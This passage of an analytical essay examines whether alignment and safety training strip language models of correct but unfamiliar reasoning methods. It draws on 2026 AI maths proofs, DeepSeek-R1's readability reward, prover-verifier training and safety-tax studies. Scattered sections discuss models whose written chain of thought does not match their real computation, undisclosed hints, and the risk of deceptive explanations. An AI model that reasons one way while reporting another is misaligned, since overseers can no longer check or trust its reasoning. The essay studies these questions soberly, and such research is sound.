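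Later work qualified both findings. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran made altered images that fooled a classifier, but a new classifier trained on them learned nothing useful, so only some of the invisible changes carry information. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that the categories in common image sets are far enough apart for a classifier, in principle, to be both accurate and resistant to such changes. By 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues had used millions of generated images to train a resistant classifier that was about 93% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 photos. Much of the original loss of accuracy therefore came from the data and methods of the time.

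The parallel shows that training can remove accurate patterns that people don't perceive, and that the resulting loss of accuracy can shrink as training improves. It is weaker evidence of what will happen in language models. Attackers could exploit the image patterns that training removed, whereas strangeness doesn't make a proof less valid. The image training also targeted fragility directly, while raters penalise strangeness only in text they see.

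### Why most methods might survive

The opposing view holds that language models get most of their abilities from human writing, so later training mainly changes how often a model uses each one, as Verma's "sculptor" remark implies. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with their aligned versions, token by token, on the same text. Both ranked the same token first at most positions, and most of the differences were stylistic, such as greetings and disclaimers. This suggests that alignment leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. It is weaker evidence about methods, because a solution may depend on a few early tokens, such as "let's use coordinates", and a change there would barely affect the average agreement.

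R1-Zero fits this view better than DeepSeek's stated hope might suggest. As training went on, it wrote longer answers, checked its work and tried alternatives. In the example DeepSeek highlights, the model is solving an equation with square roots when it stops, writes "wait" several times and goes back over its steps, as a maths student might. R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English and was often hard to read, but a model can mix languages while using a familiar method. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) proposed that such training can create a private language for a particular subject, yet it found little or no incoherence in its own tests on visual puzzles. So R1-Zero shows that training without human examples can produce strong reasoning (the next section covers its scores), but it is poor evidence of superior methods that people don't have.

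Raters also can't penalise Haiku's way of adding, because it leaves no trace in the text. When DeepSeek later trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning. Its safety reward covered the whole response, including the reasoning. The amount of pressure alignment training puts on a method therefore depends heavily on which text the developers choose to score.

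People who expect methods to survive also point out that odd text is often useless. Training that removes vestigial reasoning, for example, does no harm. Strange solutions could become rarer under either view. The views differ on whether any of the solutions that disappeared were correct, and whether the model could still produce them.

### The unit distance disproof

If models with alignment training find correct proofs by methods that people would not have used, at least some such methods survive the training. Three results from 2026 are the obvious evidence to check.

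Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. With neighboring points one unit apart, nine points in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives twelve. He believed that no arrangement could do much better than a carefully spaced grid. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$ and infinitely many $n$ (OpenAI, 2026).

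Erdős's grid works because some numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$, so a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at distance $\sqrt{65}$, and shrinking the grid makes that distance 1. The points of the grid correspond to the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are integers. Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model instead kept the primes fixed and used increasingly complicated number systems. It then projected the resulting high-dimensional grids onto the plane.

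In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain why people had missed this. Will Sawin showed that any fixed number system gives essentially the same bound as Erdős's grid, so a mathematician who tried one would see no sign that changing systems helps. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and had thought of using ever more complicated systems, but found the idea daunting. Thomas Bloom adds that few people were trying to disprove the conjecture.

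The experts regard the proof as a new use of known tools. Arul Shankar calls it "a very 'human' proof", though an extremely ingenious one, and Melanie Matchett Wood believes a suitable group of experts would have found it if they had spent the same time looking for a counterexample. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". The model was unusual in pursuing an unpromising idea.

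The odder choices in the proof were also not its best. The model tied its number systems to the prime 3, though a version tied to 2 is slightly simpler, and it tracked many primes where Sawin needed only one.

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner not trained specifically for mathematics, but its announcement does not describe the model's alignment training. The readable proof does not show how the model reasons either, because people refined its wording with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. Outside experts saw only an edited chain of thought.

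Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the remarks, suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find, which could also serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. Give experts the shortest set of hints from which they could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take $k$ bits and the reconstruction takes time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t,$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. For the unit distance disproof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that this list was fairly short, and that AI might still struggle with proofs that need a long one. He also expected that any such advantage for people would not last.

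### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move the points of space according to polynomial formulas. If a map's Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be undone near every point. The conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its modern form, is that the whole map can then be undone. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place.

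Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) names the model as Claude Fable 5. This case is the most informative of the three because Fable 5 was a released assistant, and released assistants go through safety and preference training. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* describes Fable 5 as the public version of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had once considered too capable to release. But the same article quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who cautioned that the search took real insight and was not a one-line prompt. Without the full exchange, outsiders can't tell how much of the method was Alpöge's.

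Anyone can check the counterexample quickly, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed it by computer. It is much less clear how anyone would think of it. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) gives a formula by which 1,329 coefficients of the determinant have to cancel, while a polynomial of the degree involved has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao considers it very unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

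The experts mostly judged the example itself, not the method used to find it. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem, said in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" about why the example works. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was less impressed and thought it mainly showed how many polynomials there are. A formula given without an explanation could have come from an unfamiliar method or from a familiar one that nobody wrote up.

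### The Unique Games proof

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the best candidate for a method that people find strange. A unique game is a list of constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, finding an assignment that satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the constraints is NP-hard even when some assignment satisfies almost all of them, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it. OpenAI released a proof on October 6, 2026, along with a computer-checked version.

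The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards such a proof for many years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published the messages she sent him that night. Proofs in this area typically encode values as strings of bits so that checking a few bits can expose a bad encoding. Moshkovitz wrote that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", which she also called "some alien craziness". She said that the code had a recursive construction and that the model had not used either of two well-known encodings, the long code and the short code.

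Moshkovitz complained just as much about the writing. The citations were often irrelevant, and the claims she needed were scattered over the paper, so she asked OpenAI's Astra model to assemble them. A rater who marked the paper down for its poor exposition would also be marking down a correct new construction, and preference training can't distinguish a dislike of one from a dislike of the other. Moshkovitz also still thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist, in which case the strange code isn't the only way to the result. Her messages are first impressions, written when hardly anyone had understood the proof.

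The proof came with hundreds of other results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), an unreleased internal model produced them, almost all with one agent and one prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) finds that the results vary in originality. The stated contribution of one proof, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is to make two existing methods compatible. Another proof, about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, avoids a step that had blocked earlier attempts. Only ten of the proofs came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so there is little evidence of how it arrived at the rest.

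These results rule out the idea that models can only recombine methods in the ways that people would. They are weaker evidence about alignment training. The strangest construction came from an internal model whose alignment training is not public, and the released model had a mathematician guiding it. No one has shown what either model would have found before its alignment training. A list of successes also can't show what a model has lost, because it leaves out any proof the model no longer finds. The model behind the October results was given about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372, but that count doesn't show whether alignment training kept it from solving any of the others.

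### How an unfamiliar method becomes familiar

Raters may stop disliking a strange method, because people can learn it. Within two days of the Jacobian announcement, Tao had written up an explanation that accounts for most of what had seemed miraculous. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic $(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ comes from three such products, since any of its three factors can be the linear one, so multiplication sends three different inputs to one output. But if the cubic changes very slightly, its roots move only slightly, and it stays clear which root belonged to the linear factor. So multiplication can be undone locally but not globally, which is what a counterexample needs. The problem must still be reduced to three dimensions, which Tao can do with a calculation, though he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why it works.

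Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested such learning directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess. The researchers searched its activations for concepts, represented as directions that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only the concepts that another network could learn from examples and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in them. All four did better on a new set of positions afterward.

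The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and the selection favoured concepts that are easy to teach. Still, it shows that people can understand some methods that are absent from human play. This helps preference training only if raters have the time and skill to learn such methods. A grandmaster studying chosen examples is much more likely to learn them than a rater with a few minutes for each answer.

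### The case for accepting a loss

Some loss of ability may be worth accepting if people can then check the reasoning. Suppose an unfamiliar method is right 95% of the time and a familiar one 92%. If nobody can check the unfamiliar method, all five of its errors per hundred answers get through. If readers catch half of the familiar method's eight errors, only four get through. The familiar method lets fewer errors through whenever readers catch more than three-eighths of its errors.

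Deliberate deception is also a risk. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* points out that when a system reasons with concepts people don't have, even an honest explanation needs translating, and each translation can introduce an error or a lie. Developers already give up some performance to keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language although this slightly lowered its performance, and OpenAI researchers reportedly limited looping in Astra to keep its reasoning legible.

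The case for giving up unfamiliar methods is strongest where the answer can't be checked independently of the reasoning. It is weaker in mathematics, because a computer can verify a proof however strange it is, and people can look for a better explanation afterwards. Philosophy has no such verifier, and Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, considers it important for alignment that AIs do philosophy in a human-like way. If people are going to act on a model's conclusions about what is right but can't test them, they can judge those conclusions only by the reasoning.

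Trading accuracy for readability also makes sense only if the model uses the reasoning it writes down. If training for readability only teaches a model to write a familiar derivation while it computes the answer in an unfamiliar way, as Haiku does when it describes carrying the 1, people lose accuracy and still can't check the method. Anyone who argues for accepting that loss therefore needs evidence that the model's explanations are faithful as well as readable.

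### Measurements that would separate the views

The most direct test would be to train several versions of one base model that differ only in their alignment training, then give them problems that can be solved by more than one known method.

| Measurement | Result if training removes methods | Result if methods survive |
|---|---|---|
| Sample many solutions and sort the correct ones by method | The unfamiliar method disappears, even from very large samples | It still appears, perhaps less often |
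| Show each version a few examples of the method, or retrain it briefly | The aligned version learns it no faster than a model that never used it | The aligned version recovers it much faster |
| Look for the method in the activations and interfere with it | The interference has no effect on the answer | The answer changes as the method predicts, even if the text describes something else |

Checking whether training has removed a correct method requires sorting the samples by method. Pass@k can't show this because it counts correct answers regardless of how the model reached them. A drop in variety can't show it either, since the model might just have stopped rewording the same solution.

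A separate experiment could measure how strongly raters push models towards familiar methods. Researchers would ask raters to compare correct solutions that are equally long and clear but differ in familiarity, measured by how many hints an expert would need to find them. They would tell half the raters that a computer had checked both solutions. If only the other half preferred familiar methods, the reason would be that raters can't check unfamiliar ones, and developers could remove much of this pressure by adding automatic checks. If the informed raters still preferred familiar methods, they would be penalising unfamiliarity itself, and automatic checks would not help.

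A test of whether losing the unfamiliar method matters in practice should include some problems that only that method can solve within the allowed length. A model that lost the method could still get every other problem right.

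## What readable reasoning costs in accuracy

To find out what readability costs, developers can train a model twice, with and without a reward for readable reasoning, and keep everything else the same. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a small comparison of this kind, in which readability means keeping to one language. Because R1-Zero had mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, DeepSeek added a second reward to the one for a right answer when it trained R1:

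$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}.$$

Suppose a right answer earns 1, and the model solves a problem correctly in all four attempts. Without the language reward, every advantage is zero and training changes nothing. If two attempts are entirely in Chinese and two are one-fifth English, the totals become 2, 2, 1.8 and 1.8. The mean is 1.9 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the mixed attempts get an advantage of −1. A wrong answer gets the same penalty when half of the attempts are wrong. Once a model reliably solves a problem, even a small readability reward can therefore strongly penalize correct solutions.

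DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during reinforcement learning. With it, the model kept to one language, did about as well in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning in one language. This is good evidence that the loss in accuracy was small for one small model, but the reward covers only one aspect of readability, since a chain of thought in a single language can still be impossible to follow.

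### R1's scores at each stage

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with the language reward. Next it went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning problems. Finally, it applied more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless responses.

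| Test | R1-Zero | Readable examples | First reinforcement learning | Second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese contest mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
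| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

The model trained on readable examples scored 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME. Readability may account for only part of that gap, because R1-Zero had gone through 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and the other model had not yet had any. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples, and most of the drop disappeared after the next training stage.

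The final R1 beat R1-Zero on AIME and, by a wide margin, in programming. It remained nine points behind on the Chinese contest and four behind on GPQA, and these gaps are the table's strongest evidence of a lasting loss in accuracy. They can't be attributed to readability alone, because the training stages also used different data and rewards. For example, DeepSeek found that long training on its helpfulness reward could increase that reward while making programming performance worse, so it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

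How DeepSeek made the readable examples matters more for the question of lost methods. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those with right answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model imitated that style for the rest, and people checked the results. For the later, larger set, DeepSeek again discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. DeepSeek therefore never fine-tuned R1 on a correct solution that failed these filters. It acknowledges that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". Sorting the discarded solutions by method would show whether the filters removed methods as well as untidy writing.

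The rewriting also made the text more plausible, but no more faithful to the model's computation. R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns, because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. DeepSeek warns that this style mainly reflects the developers' choices and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### Blocking a switch between languages

Researchers can also take a finished model and prevent it from mixing languages. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) first counted how often several models switched languages while solving 500 MATH problems translated into Chinese. They ignored formulas, which look the same in both languages.

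| Model | Training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Prediction only | 14.8% | 1.98 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Also fine-tuning and preference training | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Also reinforcement learning on checked answers | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | A later release of the same kind | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checked answers, without readable examples | 10.9% | 0.21 |
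| DeepSeek-R1 | The four stages above | 27.1% | 4.39 |

The first three rows suggest that training on human examples and preferences made language switching rarer but did not eliminate it, and that rewarding right answers brought it back. Li and colleagues call this conclusion preliminary because the models differ in more than one stage of training. They also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, and the share of its responses that mixed languages rose from 25% to 100%. Mixed responses scored higher than single-language ones at first, which would explain why training favoured them. But at step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher (0.611 against 0.555), and mixing still increased afterwards, so higher reward may explain only part of the rise.

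R1-Zero switched languages on fewer problems than R1, although DeepSeek had introduced the language reward to correct R1-Zero's mixing. Li and colleagues suggest that their settings may be responsible. They always took the most probable next token, whereas normal use samples from the probabilities and sometimes picks less likely tokens. They also reached the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can change what a model writes. The comparison also depends on the measure, since R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens in a language other than the prompt's, compared with 0.38% for R1.

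To test whether switching languages helps, Li and colleagues blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English words while it worked on the Chinese problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.0017). Some switches have an obvious use. For example, in a Chinese sentence about division by zero, the model wrote the English word "undefined", which is a single token. The two Chinese alternatives take two tokens each, and one can also mean "meaningless".

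On 118 questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance exam, the model instead did better when it had to reason only in Chinese. Questions like these probably appear mostly in Chinese in the training data, and Li and colleagues think the model switches to English out of a habit that usually improves accuracy but lowers it here.

The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a switch would help. To get examples, they ran the model with and without a switch at a given point and compared the final answers. Of the 2,144 switches in the MATH test data, some of which the researchers forced, 1,699 made no difference, 241 turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 204 did the reverse. Letting the classifier block harmful switches and add helpful ones raised accuracy by 1.62 points on MATH and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions. The Gaokao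 gain is weak evidence because each test used only about 24 questions, so 2.92 points is less than one question.

The 5.6-point loss probably overstates how much accuracy a model would lose if a developer trained it to use one language. QwQ-32B-Preview had learned to reason with both languages available, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that blocking one mid-solution may disrupt it. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model could adapt during training and lost little accuracy. The 5.6-point loss is also weak evidence of how much accuracy a model would lose by giving up an unfamiliar method, because a model can mix languages while using a familiar one.

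### The cost depends on the reader's language

English and Chinese dominate the training data of many models, so readable reasoning may reduce accuracy much more for a user who reads only Hindi. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) used logic puzzles in six languages to test three smaller models derived from R1, and restricted which script the models could reason in. Keeping to the puzzle language's own script made little difference to accuracy in English, French and Chinese, but it gave the lowest accuracy of any setting in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Making the models reason in Latin letters raised their accuracy on Hindi puzzles by 44% to 115%.

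Wang and colleagues also looked at which token the network would output if the computation stopped at each layer. On Hindi puzzles, Latin-script tokens dominated the middle layers of the largest model, and Hindi script appeared only in the last few. A chain of thought in Hindi may therefore be partly a translation of work the model did in a form closer to English. If so, writing it in Hindi makes it easier for a Hindi reader to follow but takes it further from the computation. However, this method shows only which words the activations resemble.

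Telling a model to use the reader's language doesn't ensure that it will. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty and asked them to reason and answer in the language of each problem. The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter model derived from R1.

| Language | Reasoning in that language, easiest level | Reasoning in that language, next level | Accuracy, easiest level | Accuracy, next level |
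|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

The model's accuracy was 4.5% on the easier problems and 35.7% on the harder ones, apparently because it had stopped using Swahili, the requested language, on the harder ones. The two levels contain different problems, so the table doesn't show exactly how much reasoning in Swahili lowers accuracy, but it is hard to think of another reason for such a large jump.

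Better training data may reduce this loss of accuracy. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only 3.35 billion parameters on English reasoning, reasoning translated into 44 other languages, and ordinary instructions in even more languages. The model reasoned in the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages, and they describe the loss of performance as minimal. It learned all these languages together, whereas most reasoning models learn to reason mainly in English and are adapted to other languages afterwards. Some of the losses in the earlier studies may therefore come from too little training in other languages rather than from any advantage of English for reasoning.

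### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Staying in one language makes a solution easier to read, but a reader may also need to check it. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used *prover-verifier games* to train models to write solutions that are easier to check. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to reject wrong ones even when the prover writes them to mislead it. Rewarding the prover for correct solutions that convince the verifier then encourages it to write solutions the verifier can check.

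This can reduce accuracy, because a correct solution that the verifier can't follow gets no reward. Suppose an unfamiliar method is right 90% of the time, but the verifier accepts only 60% of its correct solutions. A familiar method is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions. The unfamiliar method is then rewarded in 54% of attempts and the familiar one in 76%, so training favours the familiar method and accuracy falls by ten points. Training would favour the unfamiliar method if the verifier accepted more than about 84% of its correct solutions. The loss therefore depends on how capable the verifier is, just as raters who can learn an unfamiliar method are less likely to mark it down.

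More recently, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured how useful the reasoning of twelve open models is to weaker ones. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, they collected 84,396 chains of thought, gave two small models longer and longer opening portions of each, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all twelve models had solved.

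More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in usefulness. A capable model can do more of its computation within a forward pass and write down less, which leaves gaps that a small model can't fill. But the pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the four most accurate models and wrote the most useful reasoning, while Gemma-3-12B, the least accurate, ranked seventh. The models also differ in size, data and training, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model's reasoning easier to follow would make that model less accurate.

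Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tested that more directly. They trained a "speaker" model to write reasoning that other models could continue, using a method called REMUL. It cuts each chain of thought after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines and gives the pieces to three "listener" models, which finish the reasoning and answer. If $a$ is the speaker's answer and $a_{ij}$ is what listener $i$ concludes from piece $j$, the reward is

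$$r=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}[a_{ij}=a],$$

which is the number of the nine continuations that agree with the speaker. The answer doesn't have to be right.

Rewarding agreement alone lowered accuracy. Adding a reward for right answers didn't fix this, because the two rewards interfered with each other. REMUL therefore trains for agreement first, then fine-tunes the model on correct answers while ignoring the text of the reasoning, so this second step doesn't directly teach a new way of writing. The table shows the average change for Qwen3-14B, in points, over four sets of reasoning problems. Another language model rated readability.

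| Training | Accuracy | Hints disclosed | Readability rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | −3.2 | +4.1 | +1.5 |
| Right answers only | +2.8 | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Both rewards at once | −1.5 | −2.2 | about 0 |
| REMUL | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.9 |

REMUL improved accuracy and readability compared with the original model. Training for right answers alone, as a developer who didn't care about readability would do, raised accuracy above REMUL's by one point for Qwen3-14B and about one and a half points for a second model, Phi-4. That difference is a better estimate of how much readable reasoning reduced accuracy, but it is rough because the two methods also trained for right answers in different ways.

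Fine-tuning on answers alone could teach a model to reach the right answer regardless of its written reasoning. Sivakumaran and colleagues checked for this by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes into them, as Lanham and colleagues had done. Qwen3-14B's answers depended slightly less on its written reasoning after REMUL than after training for agreement alone, but more than before either kind of training. By contrast, rewarding the models only for disclosing hints lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and made Qwen3-14B's answers depend less on its reasoning. That supports Zaman and Srivastava's worry that developers will teach models to mention hints instead of describing how they reason.

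REMUL's gains are small, and some of its test sets are also small. One of the four has only 120 questions, so the two-point gain on it amounts to two or three questions. REMUL tested whether a model had disclosed a hint by searching for words, a method that Young's comparison of judges showed can overcount disclosures. The listeners were models of about the same size as the speaker, so their success doesn't show that a person could follow the reasoning.

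### Whether strange text does useful work

If a model's strange text helps it reach correct answers, removing that text could lower accuracy. But strange text can help more than no text and still help less than readable reasoning. Whether requiring readability lowers accuracy therefore depends on whether the model could do as well with readable text.

DeepSeek-R1 seemed to be an extreme example of unreadable reasoning. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reported that R1's reasoning on graduate-level science questions often turned into strings of unrelated words and word fragments. For *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran the same code with R1 hosted by a different company. In both runs, R1 attempted each of the first 100 GPQA Diamond questions three times without the answer options, and GPT-4o scored how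 illegible each chain of thought was.

| | Original server | New server |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain of thought from the new server scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of those from the original server scored 7 or more. The difference in accuracy was largest on questions where the original server's chains scored worst. When those chains averaged at least 7, the original server gave wrong answers 78% of the time and the new one 48%.

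Both servers apparently stored the model's numbers at the same reduced precision, so precision doesn't explain the difference. Most likely, the original server ran R1 incorrectly, which damaged both its text and its answers. If the other server were the faulty one, it would be hard to explain why its output was both more readable and more accurate. Nobody can check this against DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offers R1.

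Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing" and that the paper doesn't support some of its conclusions. He maintained that illegible text might still help a model somewhat, even if readable text would help more. He also recalled an experiment with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, in which more legible chains were hardly more accurate overall, though legibility correlated with accuracy on individual questions, positively on some and negatively on others. Nostalgebraist had claimed only that R1's gibberish was worse than what it could have written legibly. On that comparison, the gibberish is no evidence that readability reduces accuracy. The re-run didn't include R1-Zero, which had no readable examples to learn from.

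The odd phrases in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, are harder to explain as a server fault. Its chains of thought use words such as "overshadow", "marinade" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary text does, sometimes repeating them, as in "disclaim disclaim illusions". In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist writes that R1's gibberish looks almost like randomly picked tokens, whereas o3 usually starts in an odd but readable style that breaks down as the reasoning gets longer.

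Some researchers think o3's odd phrases are useless leftovers. An efficient shorthand would not repeat the same word several times in a row, and models from other companies reason well in much plainer English. In one informal test, a user put some of the odd words o3 often uses into a prompt. The model ignored them, but when the user replaced them with random words, it remarked on the nonsense and changed its response. This suggests o3 treats its own odd words as filler, although it may handle them differently in a prompt than in its own reasoning.

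Others reply that some of the words acquired new meanings as o3 learned to solve problems, and that readers who don't know those meanings will misunderstand the text. They point to chains of thought from before o3's safety training, which already used words in unusual ways but contained few of the long repetitions. The repetitions seem to have become common only after that training, part of which acted directly on the chain of thought. If so, alignment training made o3's reasoning harder to read, the opposite of what the worry about raters predicts.

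The two sides now largely agree that the repeated strings aren't useful. They still disagree about whether rewarding right answers normally makes a model's language drift from ordinary English, or whether o3's language drifted because of something particular to OpenAI's training. Comparing o3 with other companies' more readable models can't settle this, because developers seldom disclose whether they trained the chain of thought to be readable.

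Researchers could test whether the odd words matter by stopping o3 partway through a problem, deleting the words or replacing them with plain English, and letting the model continue. If accuracy fell after deletion but not after replacement, the words would have a meaning that plain English expresses equally well, and the reasoning could be made readable without losing accuracy. A fall in both cases would be evidence that the unfamiliar notation itself helps, provided that the translations were accurate. Researchers outside OpenAI can't run this experiment because the company doesn't release o3's full chains of thought.

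## What safety and preference training cost in accuracy and variety

Safety and preference training can make a model less accurate and can also reduce the number of ways it reaches correct answers. An accuracy test can detect only the first loss.

### How a small preference makes a method rare

In Rafailov and colleagues' formula, a reward one point higher multiplies a method's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, where a smaller β means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Even a method that the model uses fairly often can become rare if other methods earn higher rewards.

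Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem by a familiar method 80% of the time and by an unfamiliar one 20% of the time. Both always work, but raters score the familiar one a point higher. With β = 0.25, that point multiplies the odds of the familiar method by $e^4$, or about 55, which takes them from 4 to 1 to about 218 to 1. The unfamiliar method's share falls to 0.46%. A sample of 100 solutions would almost certainly have included it before training, but has about a 37% chance of including it afterwards.

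After training, the model still uses the unfamiliar method, but less often. Pass@100, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is right, stays near 100% on problems that either method can solve but falls to about 37% on problems that only the unfamiliar method can solve. A test consisting mostly of problems that can be solved in several ways would barely show the change.

### The safety tax

The clearest measurements of lost accuracy come from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions with safer responses. They did this once with responses that gave a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal (DirectRefusal), and once with responses that contained long chains of thought (SafeChain). The last column below shows the percentage of harmful test questions that got a harmful answer.

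| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model almost entirely safe on this test, but reduced its accuracy to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy by seven points on average and removed only half of the harmful answers.

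Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models on GPQA. Training on DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered accuracy by one point for a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and by eight points for LIMO. It also failed to reduce LIMO's rate of harmful answers. Another R1-derived model had written the SafeChain examples, so Huang and colleagues suspect that safety data lowers accuracy less when it resembles what the model would already write.

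These scores don't show that the models lost any methods. A thousand examples of thinking briefly and then refusing may teach a model to think briefly about everything, including contest mathematics. It would then fail problems that it still knew how to solve. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines the tax formally as the drop in a model's reasoning performance,

$$\Delta_r=\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0),$$

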